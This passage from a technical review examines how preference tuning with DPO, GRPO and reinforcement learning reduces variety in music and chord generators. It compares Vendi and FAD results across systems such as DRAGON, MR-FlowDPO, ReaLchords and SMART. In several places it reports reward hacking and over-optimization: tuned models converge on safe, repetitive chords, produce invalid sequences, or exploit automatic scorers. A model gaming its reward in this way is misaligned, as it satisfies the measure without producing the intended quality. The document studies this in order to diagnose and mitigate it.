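The test cannot detect a loss of diversity among clips for the same prompt because it uses only one clip per prompt. Each training set also contains only one clip per prompt, so the Vendi reward never compares two clips for the same prompt. The diversity reward in the distillation work did compare such clips, which makes its gains not comparable with DRAGON's. Generating ten clips for each of 218 prompts would have measured within-prompt diversity with no more computation than the published test.

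The Vendi reward and the Vendi test both used CLAP embeddings, so the 41% gain has no independent confirmation. The losses are not fully independent of the rewards either, because the aesthetics predictor takes CLAP embeddings as input and six of the eight per-song FAD rewards use CLAP. Most of these rewards therefore directly favor certain regions of the space in which the team measured variety. The clearest exception is the model tuned on per-song FAD with VAE embeddings of Adobe's music. Its reward did not use CLAP, yet its Vendi score in CLAP's space fell by 42%, from 12.23 to 7.06. This is the largest loss caused by any reward in the paper and the hardest to attribute to the way variety was measured. The team could have tested the Vendi gain in the same way, by recomputing the score with VAE embeddings.

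The paper also gives no Vendi score for human-made music. Adobe's test set contains 800 captioned pieces, and scoring them alongside music generated from the same captions would have shown how varied the base model was compared with human-made music. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a score of 17 is closer to the variety of real music or well beyond it.

Listeners judged two of the tuned models, the one tuned on per-song FAD, which had lost 42% of its variety, and the one tuned on aesthetics. For each model, 21 raters heard 20 blind pairs of clips, one from the tuned model and one from the base model, and chose the clip with better overall quality. The per-song FAD model won 256 of 420 comparisons (61.0%), and the aesthetics model won 253 (60.2%). Both results are clearly above chance, and Bai and colleagues put the lower limits of the true win rates at about 56–57%. They suggest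 that the aesthetics model did slightly worse because it overfitted to the predictor, but a difference of three judgments is too small to need an explanation.

DRAGON's listening test, like MusicRL's, used one clip per prompt, so raters could not notice the loss of variety. Each clip lasted only five seconds. The test included no model tuned on dataset FAD or the Vendi score, so the only evidence that those models make good or varied music comes from automatic measures.

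## What do music and song generators tuned with DPO or GRPO report about variety?

Herremans and Roy conclude that preference tuning improves generated music "while preserving diversity". Their main examples are MusicRL and DiffRhythm+, a song generator tuned with DPO, but neither project measured diversity. MR-FlowDPO, which also uses DPO, reports better music but no measure of diversity. The headline results for StepAudio 3 Music don't include one either.

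The three DPO systems are quite different. In *DiffRhythm+*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tuned a flow model that turns lyrics and a style prompt into a complete song with vocals. In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from two flow models for instrumental music, with 400 million and one billion parameters. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a token model that generates songs of up to five and a half minutes.

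In the table, arrows point from the base model to the tuned one, and a dash means the abstract gives no figure. The MR-FlowDPO scores come from MusicCaps, a public set of captioned recordings.

| System | Tuning method | Source of preferences | Clips per prompt for pairs | Scores before and after | Diversity measure | Loss of variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRhythm+, Chen and colleagues | DPO on a flow model | Automatic scorers (SongEval, Audiobox) | Not stated | Mean song score (1–5) 2.86 → 3.19 | None | Not tested |
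| MR-FlowDPO 400M, Ziv and colleagues | DPO on a flow model, with scores added to the prompt | Automatic scorers (CLAP, Audiobox, HuBERT) | 16 | Production quality 7.08 → 8.10; enjoyment 6.50 → 7.18; CLAP 0.29 → 0.28; FAD 2.70 → 6.47 | None | Not tested |
| MR-FlowDPO 1B, Ziv and colleagues | Same | Same | 16 | Production quality 7.13 → 8.26; enjoyment 6.69 → 7.72; CLAP 0.29 → 0.27; FAD 4.96 → 11.26 | None | Not tested |
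| StepAudio 3 Music, Feng and colleagues | DPO on a token model | Expert judgments | – | – | None in the headline results | No headline result |

DRAGON found no loss of variety, at least across prompts, when it tuned a model on dataset FAD with Adobe's captions. The model's Vendi score ended 2% above the base model's. DiffRhythm+ and MR-FlowDPO did not test for a loss, and their published scores are compatible both with no loss and with a model that returns one fixed clip for each prompt.

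Chen and colleagues say their system increases diversity and credit its style prompts, which can be text or a reference recording, but they report no metric for diversity. One of their scores, "production complexity", measures how many kinds of sound a single song contains, so a model that produces the same rich arrangement every time can still score high.

### From a set of clips to a pair

Paying listeners to choose the better clip in each pair is expensive, so both flow-model teams used automatic scorers. Chen and colleagues built their pairs in four steps:

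1. The model generates a batch of songs.
2. SongEval, a scorer designed for whole songs, rates those with vocals from 1 to 5. It can't rate instrumentals, so Audiobox Aesthetics, a scorer for audio in general, rates them from 1 to 10, and the team rescales the result.
3. The song with the highest score becomes the winner, and the song with the lowest becomes the loser.
4. The pair goes into the training set only if the scores differ by more than 0.4 and the winner scores above 3.

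The paper does not give the size of a batch, though its formulas treat the two songs as answers to the same prompt.

Ziv and colleagues generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts and scored each clip in three ways. They used CLAP to score how well the clip fit the prompt and Audiobox to score its production quality. For the third score, "semantic consistency", they used HuBERT, a network that learns to fill in masked stretches of audio, after retraining it on music.

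Sixteen clips per prompt form 120 pairs, so the 20,000 prompts gave 2.4 million candidate pairs. The winner of a pair had to lead on all three scores, by a margin in the top 5% of all differences on one score and above the median difference on the other two. The team used 90,000 pairs, about one in 27. Each score was the one with the top-5% lead in a third of them.

These rules affect which kinds of variety the tuning acts on. Pairs with a large score gap can only come from prompts where the base model's clips differ a lot in score, so tuning acts most strongly on those prompts. Some of the difference comes from bad music, which tuning should remove. But if a scorer also gives low scores to a legitimate style, the same rules select pairs in which that style loses.

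In DiffRhythm+, a song needs a SongEval score of at least 3 to win a preference pair. In a test of 200 songs from the base model, 81 scored below 3. If SongEval always scores one way of answering a prompt below 3, songs of that kind can appear in pairs only as the loser.

DPO also protects the remaining variety only indirectly. Its loss compares the tuned model with the base model just on the clips in the pairs. When a team keeps the best and worst of 16 clips, the other 14 have no direct influence on training. A style that appears only among those 14 could become more or less common as a side effect.

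Both teams set β, which controls DPO's penalty for moving away from the base model, to 2,000. In a flow model, β multiplies differences in prediction error instead of differences in log-probability, so 2,000 can't be compared with values like 0.1 in the earlier examples. The value doesn't show whether the penalty was strong or how much variety survived.

Chen and colleagues also tried using real recordings as winners and generated songs as losers. The mean score was 2.94, compared with 3.19 when the winners were also generated, so they used generated winners. Real recordings might have pulled the model toward the range of human-made music, while generated winners come only from what the model already produces. They compared the options only by score, so the effect on variety is unknown.

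### How much did the music improve?

Fine-tuning DiffRhythm+ on selected recordings raised its mean automatic score only from 2.80 to 2.86, and DPO then raised it to 3.19. The share of songs scoring at least 3 rose from 59.5% to 81.5%, which is very unlikely to be chance with 200 songs per model.

The scores also bunched together, with 72.5% of songs scoring between 3 and 4 after DPO, up from 55% before. The team wanted this narrowing of quality, as the scorer measures it. It doesn't show whether the music became less varied, because a folk ballad and a techno track can both score 3.5.

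Chen and colleagues used the same scorers, Audiobox and SongEval, to select the 25,000 hours of music for fine-tuning, then to choose the DPO pairs and to evaluate the finished system. The base model in the DPO comparison had therefore already been trained on music that these scorers rated highly. If the scorers favor certain styles, some variety may have been lost before DPO began, and comparing the models before and after DPO would not measure that loss.

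Thirty listeners, half of them music experts, also rated DiffRhythm+ against other systems. They generally preferred it to the original DiffRhythm, but besides using DPO, DiffRhythm+ had more training data and handled style prompts differently. The listening test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of DPO on quality, let alone variety.

The evidence of better quality is stronger for MR-FlowDPO because listeners compared each tuned model directly with its base model. Ziv and colleagues used 100 prompts and collected five judgments for each pair of clips. They report the net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

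| Net win rate over the base model | 400M model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 25 ± 12 | 17 ± 10 |
| Audio quality | 12 ± 12 | 43 ± 11 |
| Musicality | 20 ± 12 | 17 ± 10 |
| Fit to the prompt | 24 ± 12 | 2 ± 9 |

Like the MusicRL and DRAGON tests, this one used a single clip from each model per prompt, so it could not detect a loss of variety within prompts. Listeners were told to consider which clip was more "interesting and creative" when judging musicality, but they were still judging individual clips.

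The paper also breaks down listeners' preferences by genre. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average preference for the tuned model was 0.22, and it was above zero in all 18 categories. This is limited evidence against one kind of collapse, in which tuning ruins some common genres in exchange for gains in others. Preference was strongest for industrial (0.68), funk (0.63) and Latin music (0.53), and weakest for classical, acoustic and soul (0.08 each). The margins of error for several genres are above 0.4, so this order may be chance, though a scorer that favors a steady beat could also produce it.

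MR-FlowDPO measures one kind of musical variation, the change of tempo within a clip, by estimating the tempo in windows of 3.33 seconds and taking the standard deviation of the estimates. On MusicCaps, this standard deviation fell from 9.09 to 7.57 beats per minute for the smaller model and from 8.01 to 6.11 for the larger one. Ziv and colleagues count this as an improvement in rhythmic stability, which is reasonable for most of the music they generate. The measure does not cover variety between clips, so a model whose every clip ran at exactly 120 beats per minute would get a perfect score of zero.

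### Could one scorer favor one production style?

An automatic scorer applies the same standard to every prompt, so even a small bias can affect the whole output. Suppose half of the base model's clips for a prompt sound polished and half sound lo-fi. Musical quality follows the same bell curve in both groups, but the scorer adds half a standard deviation to the score of every polished clip.

If a team picks one clip of each kind at random, the polished one gets the higher score about 64% of the time. The bias is stronger if the team takes the best and worst of 16 clips, since the winner is then polished about 71% of the time and the loser is lo-fi equally often. Pairs in which polished beats lo-fi are about six times as common as the reverse, although the music is equally good in both groups. DPO would push the model toward the polished sound on this prompt and any other with the same bias.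 The biases of a mixed group of listeners might partly cancel out.

This is a hypothesis. Neither flow-model project measured production style before and after tuning, but some of their results bear on it.

Audiobox scores some generated songs higher than human-made ones. In the DiffRhythm+ tests, one version of the model averaged 7.98 for production quality, compared with 7.79 for human-made songs. Chen and colleagues take such results as a sign that the scorer may overestimate quality. The results suggest that Audiobox scores songs higher for something generated songs have more of than real recordings, possibly a clean and uniform sound.

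Ziv and colleagues also compared 32,000 automatic pairs with 32,000 pairs chosen by people, using clips from the same pool. They measured FAD against 1,000 high-quality instrumental tracks held out from training.

| Model (400M) | Production quality | Enjoyment | FAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.58 | 6.90 | 0.78 |
| 32,000 human pairs | 7.80 | 7.21 | 0.82 |
| 32,000 automatic pairs | 7.90 | 7.11 | 0.92 |
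| 90,000 automatic pairs | 8.08 | 7.31 | 1.23 |

The human pairs raised predicted enjoyment slightly more and moved the output less far from real music. This would be expected if automatic scorers push more consistently in one direction. But the differences in results between the two sets of 32,000 pairs are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so they could be due to chance.

The choice of scorers mattered more. Tuning on prompt fit alone raised FAD from 0.78 to 1.04, and adding production quality raised it to 1.99. Adding semantic consistency as a third score lowered it to 1.76. Replacing semantic consistency with a second Audiobox score, predicted enjoyment, raised FAD to 2.32, and production quality reached 8.39. Ziv and colleagues describe this last result as over-optimization of audio quality.

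The semantic consistency score could separately affect variety. The team sorted HuBERT's internal features into 1,024 clusters and calculated how clearly each moment of a clip belonged to a single cluster. The score is the average of log(highest cluster probability). It is high when every moment sounds like a typical example of something in the training music, and lower when sounds fall between clusters. Very high scores often came from silence or noise, so the team excluded clips that scored above a maximum. An unusual blend of instruments may score lower even if it is well played, but this too would need to be tested.

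One could test the production-style hypothesis directly by comparing acoustic features that listeners associate with production, such as loudness, brightness, reverberation and stereo width. If a scorer gives higher scores to one sound, these features should vary less across the tuned model's clips for a prompt than across the base model's. Training two copies of the model on pairs from different scorers would then show whether each copy converges on a different sound.

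### What can a rise in FAD show?

DPO more than doubled FAD on MusicCaps for both MR-FlowDPO models. Because FAD depends on both quality and variety, the rise doesn't show whether the output became less varied.

Two models can have the same FAD even if one has lost all its variety and the other has lost none. In one dimension, let the reference music have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model whose clips have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 is as varied as the reference, but its FAD is 1 because its mean has shifted. A model that always produces the same clip, exactly at 0, also has a FAD of 1.

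Cleaner sound may explain part of the increase in FAD. MusicCaps includes live and amateur recordings, and one of its captions describes drum hits that overload the speakers. A generator that always produces studio sound matches such recordings less closely, even if listeners prefer the result. But cleaner sound can't fully explain the increase, because FAD also rose against the team's high-quality tracks, from 0.78 to 1.76 for the smaller model and from 1.73 to 2.73 for the larger one.

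Some of the increase may have come from the prompts rather than from DPO. MR-FlowDPO adds a line to every prompt that states the three scores the clip should have. During tuning, the line gives the winner's actual scores. At generation time, it always gives the 99th percentile of the winners' scores. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability of each clip by its chance of having such high scores. Prompting for high scores can therefore narrow the output in the same way as tuning on a reward.

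On MusicCaps, the base model had a FAD of 2.70, a model that learned these score prompts in pretraining without DPO had 8.73, and the model with both DPO and score prompts had 6.47. On the team's own test set, DPO without score prompts raised FAD from 0.78 to 2.10. Either change can thus raise FAD on its own. A test of DPO's effect on variety would need to control for score prompts, as for guidance, by using them with both models or with neither.

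Scores can improve without a rise in FAD. When the team dropped the rule that the winner must lead on all three scores, production quality still rose from 7.58 to 7.99, and FAD was 0.76, practically the same as the base model's, though spread can shrink even when FAD doesn't change. Other versions without this rule, trained for 20 epochs, had FADs between 1.16 and 1.52, so the result depends on the details of training.

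Researchers could get more information from the same calculation. FAD requires the covariance matrix Σ of the generated clips, and for two clips x and y drawn independently from the set,

average of |x − y|² = 2 tr(Σ)

Computing FAD therefore already gives the average squared distance between clips. Publishing tr(Σ) for the base and tuned models would show whether the clips became less spread out overall after tuning. With one clip per prompt, this would measure only variety across prompts.

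Ziv and colleagues had already generated 16 clips from the base model for each of 20,000 prompts. They could compare variety within prompts before and after tuning by generating 16 clips from the tuned model for just 100 of those prompts, which would take 1,600 more clips and no listeners.

### Token models, sheet music and GRPO

StepAudio 3 Music combines a language model that predicts 50 music tokens per second with a separate flow model that turns them into sound. Feng and colleagues used DPO to align the output with experts' judgments of musical quality and of how well it met the user's conditions. They report that the system had the highest Audiobox scores for enjoyment, usefulness and production quality among those they tested. It ranked third, with a quality rating of 1,105, in the preliminary rankings of a public leaderboard for songs with vocals. These results compare the finished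 system with its competitors, so they do not isolate the effect of DPO.

Before predicting the music tokens, the system's language model can write a plan in ABC notation, a text format for sheet music, with the tempo, key, chords and melody. These plans would make variety unusually easy to study. A researcher could generate ten for each prompt before and after DPO, transpose them to one key and count the distinct chord progressions. This would show directly whether harmony had become less varied, without needing an embedding model. However, Feng and colleagues say it is still an open question how closely the audio follows the plans, so the test might not reflect variety in the finished music.

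The same counts would work for NotaGen, a generator of classical sheet music that Herremans and Roy list among the systems tuned with a form of DPO. General audio generators need embeddings or acoustic features instead. For two of these, Tango 2 and TangoFlux, the preferences are based only on how well the audio fits the prompt, according to Ziv and colleagues. DRAGON's CLAP reward lowered variety across prompts by 22%. That is a reason to test systems like these, but the result may not carry over to a different model and training method.

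TangoFlux also adds the ordinary flow-matching loss on the winning clip to the DPO loss, which might keep the model closer to realistic audio. The extra term did not help in a preliminary test on MR-FlowDPO, where FAD was 1.36 with it and 1.23 without it. The test did not measure variety.

The MR-FlowDPO study includes MusicGen, probably the best-known open token model for music, only as an untuned comparison. Listeners had no clear overall preference between MusicGen and the tuned 400M model, which had a net win rate of 2 ± 12.

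None of the systems in the table uses GRPO, so their results do not show how it affects variety in audio. DiverseGRPO found that generated images became more alike late in training, which is a reason for concern. A GRPO run already produces most of the data needed to test for this in audio, because every training step generates a group of clips for the same prompt. A developer could record the average distance between clips in each group from the start of training to the end, though the prompts would need to stay comparable from step to step.

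### Image generators tuned with DPO

*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of monitoring for image generators. The team tuned versions of Stable Diffusion on about 851,000 pairs of images. Throughout training, they tracked the average perceptual distance between images for the same prompt and a measure of how much the images' content varied. Standard DPO kept less variety than the team's own variant on both measures, and the gap widened during training. The variant penalizes changes more heavily in directions where the base model's predictions are most sensitive, which is meant to keep images realistic while leaving more freedom elsewhere. The paper shows the diversity results as curves without giving values in the text, so the size of the loss is hard to state, and the comparison comes from the developers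 of the competing method. FID, the image counterpart of FAD, also rose during standard DPO training, so the images moved further from real data while varying less than the variant's images. This makes a loss of variety a plausible part of MR-FlowDPO's rise in FAD, but confirming it would require measuring distances between music clips generated from the same prompt.

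## How much variety did chord and piano models lose under reinforcement learning?

In a model that adds chords to melodies, reinforcement learning (RL) reduced variety, as measured by the Vendi score, by 29% on songs like those in its training data and by 51% on an unfamiliar collection. Adding a reward for chords that a second network could not tell from human ones brought variety back to about the level of human-written chords. Long RL training also made a piano model's pieces visibly more alike, but its developers did not calculate by how much.

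Loss of variety is easier to see in chord and piano models because researchers can count the notes or chords directly. They can also play every piece on the same instrument, so differences in sound quality do not affect the comparison.

### Early penalties for repetition

In the first projects, the base model repeated itself more than the tuned versions did. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs, and 63.3% of the network's notes were in stretches of excessive repetition. The paper then tuned the network on rules of music theory, such as staying in key, with a penalty of 100 points each time it repeated a note too often. Two of the three tuned versions also had a KL penalty, and the third had a reward for notes that the base model made likely. The share of excessively repeated notes fell to 0.03% or less in all three, and listeners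 rated their melodies significantly higher than the base model's.

Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *RL-Duet*, trained a model to add a second part to one line of a Bach chorale. Its reward came mostly from networks that estimate how well each note fits the music around it, but the model also lost a point when it repeated a note too many times. The base model averaged 2.35 pitches per bar and the tuned model 3.37, compared with 3.25 in Bach's parts. Listeners preferred the tuned model in 58.42% of 2,000 votes.

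Both projects increased variety within a piece, but neither measured how much one piece differed from another. RL-Duet could not have lost variety across outputs for the same input, because its base and tuned models both always chose the most likely note. Each model therefore produced only one part for a given input.

### Safer chords in ReaLchords

In *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) tuned a model that accompanies a live player. At every sixteenth note, it chooses a chord based on the melody and chords so far, without access to the note the player is about to play. The base model had learned from human-written songs, where the chords nearly always fit. After playing a wrong chord, it tended to continue its progression regardless of the melody.

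The tuning used two kinds of reward network. One turns the melody and the chords into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are, and the other estimates the probability that the melody and chords come from the same song. The model also learned to imitate a teacher model that receives the whole melody in advance.

Harmony here is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord. Variety is measured by the entropy of chord lengths, and the exponential of that entropy gives the effective number of lengths.

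| Model | Harmony | Chord-length entropy (nats) | Effective number of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.0% | 2.21 | 9.1 |
| Teacher imitation without reward networks | 46.4% | 1.80 | 6.0 |
| ReaLchords | 48.2% | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| ReaLchords-M | 54.3% | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Human-written chords | 70.9% | 2.19 | 8.9 |

ReaLchords lost more than half of the base model's effective variety in chord lengths, and mostly held its chords for two or four beats. Wu and colleagues describe this as a tendency towards "safer" progressions. Imitating the teacher accounts for about half of the drop in chord-length entropy. The teacher's entropy was only 1.90, so the model may have copied the teacher's narrower range of rhythms.

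Better harmony did not always come with less variety. ReaLchords-M, which also has reward networks that judge short passages, scored higher than ReaLchords on both harmony and entropy, but the difference in entropy could be due to chance because the 95% intervals over three training runs overlap.

A penalty for holding a chord longer than eight beats did not restore variety. It cut the share of long chords in the output from 0.78%, which was close to the 0.71% in human-written music, to 0.02%. But the entropy was 1.25, compared with 1.31 without the penalty, and the choice of rhythms remained narrow. When the team tried a method similar to RL-Duet's on the same task, the model repeated one chord, even with all the penalties.

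Ten musicians compared eight-second clips, with each of four systems appearing in 96 pairings. They significantly preferred both versions of ReaLchords to the base model and to the version that only imitated the teacher. Like the MusicRL test, this one could not detect a collapse in variety among outputs for the same prompt.

### Rewarding chords that resemble human ones

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025), by the lead author of ReaLchords and a new team, treats the repetition of safe chords as reward hacking. A model that cannot see the next note does well with chords that fit many possible notes. In C major, for example, the chords C and G together contain five of the key's seven notes. Alternating between them would often fit the melody but would soon bore the player.

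Their remedy is a discriminator, a network trained to tell the model's chord sequences from human-written ones. It reads the chords without the melody and outputs D, the estimated probability that the sequence is human. The chord model then earns an extra reward of

−log(1 − D)

The reward for realism is about 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5, and 2.30 when D is 0.9. The full reward is an equally weighted sum of this reward, the reward for fitting the melody, and a set of penalties. Realistic chords that ignore the melody lose the reward for fit, while repetitive chords that fit the melody lose the reward for realism.

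The formula also shows why this can protect variety, even though the discriminator scores one sequence at a time. An ideal discriminator, trained on equal numbers of human and generated sequences, would output

D(y) = human(y) / [human(y) + tuned(y)]

where human(y) and tuned(y) are the probabilities of the sequence y in human music and in the model's output. The extra reward is then

log[1 + human(y) / tuned(y)]

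Suppose a two-chord loop makes up 10% of human sequences but 50% of the model's. The discriminator's reward for the loop is log 1.2, or about 0.18. For another progression that is equally common in human music but makes up only 2% of the model's output, the reward is log 6, or about 1.79. The reward for a progression therefore falls as the model overuses it, as with the diversity reward in the distillation work. But the discriminator favors the mix found in human music, while a reward for distance between outputs can favor progressions that people would never play.

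A real discriminator only approximates this ideal, and training it alongside the chord model is difficult. If it becomes too accurate, every generated sequence gets a D near zero, and the reward no longer indicates which sequences are better. Each update to the discriminator also changes the reward that the chord model is trying to earn. Wu and colleagues handle this with a two-stage schedule:

1. For the first 200 updates of the chord model, the discriminator updates once after every five.
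2. For the remaining 800, it updates only when its reward, averaged over the last three chord-model updates, exceeds 1.0.

For a single sequence, a reward of 1.0 corresponds to a discriminator output (D) of about 0.63. In the second stage, the discriminator therefore stays fixed until it scores the model's chords as more likely human than not. It updated 40 times in the first stage and 27 times in the second.

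### How much variety came back?

The team measured harmony as before, and measured variety with the Vendi score over accompaniments to different melodies. They tested the models on songs from the same three collections as the training data, and on Wikifonia, a fourth collection not used to train the chord models. The two test sets differ in size, so their Vendi scores cannot be compared.

| Model | Harmony, test set | Vendi, test set | Harmony, Wikifonia | Vendi, Wikifonia |
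|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords (reproduction) | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| RL without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| RL with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| GRPO without discriminator | 0.459 | 16.9 | 0.443 | 7.0 |
| GRPO with discriminator | 0.478 | 26.6 | 0.461 | 11.6 |
| Human-written chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

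The version without the discriminator is otherwise identical to the full method, so comparing the two isolates the discriminator's effect. The discriminator recovered about two thirds of the lost Vendi score on the test set and two fifths on Wikifonia. It also slightly improved harmony on both.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. On Wikifonia, the base model's chords were about 50% more varied than the human ones but matched the melody only 36% of the time, so much of that variety was probably wrong chords. Human-written chords are a better standard than the base model's, and measured against them, the results on the two collections are similar. Without the discriminator, the Vendi score was 25% below the human level on the test set and 27% below it on Wikifonia. With the discriminator, it was 5% below on the test set and 3% above on Wikifonia.

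This study repeated the training, unlike most of the studies of audio generators. Over three runs, the mean Vendi score on the test set was 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.1. On Wikifonia, the means were 11.1 and 8.1, with standard deviations below 0.5. The higher scores with the discriminator are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

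The version without the discriminator lost variety despite two common safeguards, a KL penalty and a small reward for keeping each choice of chord uncertain. The KL penalty was weak and measured divergence from a teacher model given the whole melody, so this result does not show how a penalty tied to the base model would affect variety. Wu and colleagues cite the earlier ReaLchords work as finding that a penalty tied to the base model fails to produce a good accompanist.

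The Vendi score uses vectors from one of the networks that supplied the reward for fitting the melody, so the measured loss of variety is not fully independent of the reward. The gain from the discriminator is better evidence because the discriminator is a separate network that does not use those vectors. The test melodies are also in different keys, so a model that only transposed one progression could still get a fairly high Vendi score.

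The number of different notes per chord, reported in the paper's appendix, supports the result without any embedding. Human-written chords in the test set average 3.28 different notes, because songs mix three-note chords with richer ones. The average was 3.22 for the base model, 3.00 for RL without the discriminator, and 3.18 with it. Wu and colleagues call these figures very close and report them to show that no model raised its harmony score by using dense chords. But an average of 3.00 suggests that the model trained without the discriminator had almost stopped using anything except three-note chords. If every chord has either three or four notes, the share of four-note chords was 22% for the base model, zero for RL without the discriminator, and 18% with it.

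Doubling the weight on the discriminator lowered harmony on the test set from 0.497 to 0.456 and left the Vendi score about the same. Giving the discriminator the melody as input reduced the Vendi score to 23.5, possibly because the discriminator could then memorize particular songs.

The hand-written penalties were still necessary. When the team removed them, the model exploited the other rewards by producing invalid chord sequences. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) gives a more recent example of how sensitive such training can be. It uses GRPO to train language models to write music that meets several requirements at once. Without a bonus for meeting all of them, one model produced 19 pieces that repeated notes until they reached the length limit.

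The largest measured loss of variety came when a second model improvised the melody and responded to the chords. RL without the discriminator reduced the Vendi score from 18.1 to 5.7, a fall of 69%, and harmony from 0.65 to 0.54. With the discriminator, the scores were 12.9 and 0.65. Neither tuned model beat the base model on either measure in this test. Wu and colleagues explain that the melody model had learned to accommodate its partner, which a human player may not do.

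### Playing with twelve musicians

Twelve experienced musicians, most with more than ten years of practice, then played in person with the base model, ReaLchords and the model trained with the discriminator. The order varied, and the musicians did not know which model they were playing with. With each one, they played a set melody, improvised with a key change halfway through, and improvised while paying attention to the upcoming chords. Each task took one to two minutes.

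After trying each model, the musicians rated three statements on a five-point scale: that the harmony matched their melody, that the model adapted quickly, and that they felt in control. The model with the discriminator had the highest average on all three. Its advantage over ReaLchords was statistically significant for adaptation speed and control, but not for harmony.

The recordings show the same pattern as the simulations, with smaller differences. The Vendi score was 12.5 for the base model, 9.8 for ReaLchords and 11.8 for the model with the discriminator. Harmony scores were nearly equal, at 0.45 to 0.47. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords", so a player could hear at least some of the loss of variety.

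The study does not show that the discriminator caused the better ratings. ReaLchords had trained on only one of the three song collections and had no reward for uncertainty. The study did not include the closer comparison, RL without the discriminator, and the musicians did not rate variety. Wu and colleagues attribute the better experience to greater diversity, but the model may have felt more responsive for other reasons, such as its wider training data.

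### A piano model tuned on an audio score

*SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) used GRPO to tune a model that writes piano music as MIDI, a format that stores the pitch, timing and loudness of notes. The reward was Audiobox's enjoyment score. Because Audiobox rates recordings, the team first turned each piece into audio with sampled piano sounds, and Audiobox scored the first ten seconds. At each training step, the model wrote eight pieces for each of eight prompts, which contained only a time signature and a tempo.

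After 200 tuning steps, the team compared 1,000 pieces from each model. The tuned model used more notes and more simultaneous pitches, left fewer pauses, and covered a wider range of pitch and loudness. It also played more low notes, played more softly, and probably used more notes from outside the key.

Some of these changes increased variety within a piece, but pieces became more alike in at least one respect. Their note counts clustered around 70, whereas the base model sometimes wrote very few notes. Part of this narrowing was an improvement, since the base model occasionally produced silence.

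Fourteen people from a university computer science department each rated 30 excerpts for enjoyment from 1 to 10, half from the tuned model and half from the base model. After the team removed silent excerpts and their counterparts, 399 ratings remained. The tuned model scored 1.22 points higher than the base model's average of about 4.1, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 1.83. According to the published table, this estimate accounts for differences between listeners but not between the 15 prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

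Jonason and colleagues then trained for 1,000 steps, once with the same KL penalty and once without any. Audiobox scores rose further, and the team concluded that variety had dropped dramatically. They judged this from average piano rolls, charts of how often 1,000 pieces play each pitch at each moment of the first 16 beats. The charts showed clear patterns, which appear when many pieces play the same notes at the same time, rather than the blur that varied pieces produce. The listening study used only the 200-step model, so it does not show how people would rate the 1,000-step models.

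The paper gives no diversity score, but a researcher could calculate one from an average piano roll. If a share p of the pieces plays a certain pitch at a certain moment, two randomly chosen pieces differ at that point with probability 2p(1 − p). Adding this up over all pitches and moments gives the average number of points at which two pieces differ. For example, if every piece plays one of ten equally common pitches at a given moment, two pieces differ at 1.8 points on average for that moment, and the figure falls to zero if they all play the same pitch. As with chord counts, the researcher would first have to transpose the pieces to one key.

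The prompts specify very little, so most of the variety between these pieces has to come from the model. A sharp average piano roll is therefore stronger evidence of collapse here than it would be for a model that follows detailed descriptions.

### Which results apply to audio generators?

The pressure towards safe output should also apply to audio, because it comes from scoring each output separately and does not depend on how the model represents music. GRPO does not remove it. In the chord experiments, GRPO without the discriminator lowered the base model's Vendi score on the test set by 43%, compared with 29% for the usual RL algorithm, although the paper reports only one GRPO run. *SymphonyGen* (2026) describes a GRPO reward for orchestral music that could have a similar effect. It scores each piece by its similarity to the average embedding of a few reference recordings, which pushes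 every piece towards the same point.

SMART is the most relevant to audio generators tuned on Audiobox scores, including DiffRhythm+ and MR-FlowDPO. It used the same piano sounds throughout, so the model could raise its score only by changing the notes. This shows that Audiobox rewards certain ways of playing as well as clean production. In the team's sample of real recordings, an excerpt of a Chopin waltz scored 7.60 for enjoyment and one of John Cage's pieces for prepared piano scored 5.96. A full audio generator might drift towards the same dense, continuous playing, but it could also raise its score through cleaner production, and how much it would rely on each is unknown.

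The size of these losses does not carry over to large audio generators. A melody restricts which chords make sense far more than a prompt like "upbeat workout music" restricts a recording. The chord model also started from a base that matched the melody only about 37% of the time, so many of the choices it could lose were bad ones. A large audio generator may start with better music, so more of the variety it loses could be worth keeping.

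The discriminator would be harder to use with audio. It could distinguish generated audio from real recordings by traces of the codec or other small artifacts instead of by the music. The extra reward would then improve the sound without protecting variety in melody or harmony. Developers could instead give the discriminator chords and beats detected in the audio, but detection errors might then become the easiest way to distinguish generated music from real music.

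## Do listeners hear the variety that a diversity reward adds?

Listeners heard some of the added variety in a test by Cideron and colleagues. The student model rewarded for making its clips differ (β = 15) sounded clearly more varied than the guided model it had learned from. It sounded no more varied than MusicRL-R without guidance, although its automatic diversity score was much higher. DRAGON also rewarded variety but did not test whether listeners heard it, so the evidence for audio generators comes largely from this one study.

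### What the embedding model learned to notice

The diversity reward can only count differences that its embedding model registers. Cideron and colleagues trained that model around one question: do two excerpts come from the same recording? They cut music from MusicLM's training data into four-second chunks that do not overlap. As Cideron and colleagues describe it, training moves chunks of the same song close together and pushes chunks of different songs apart. The loss compares three chunks at a time:

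loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

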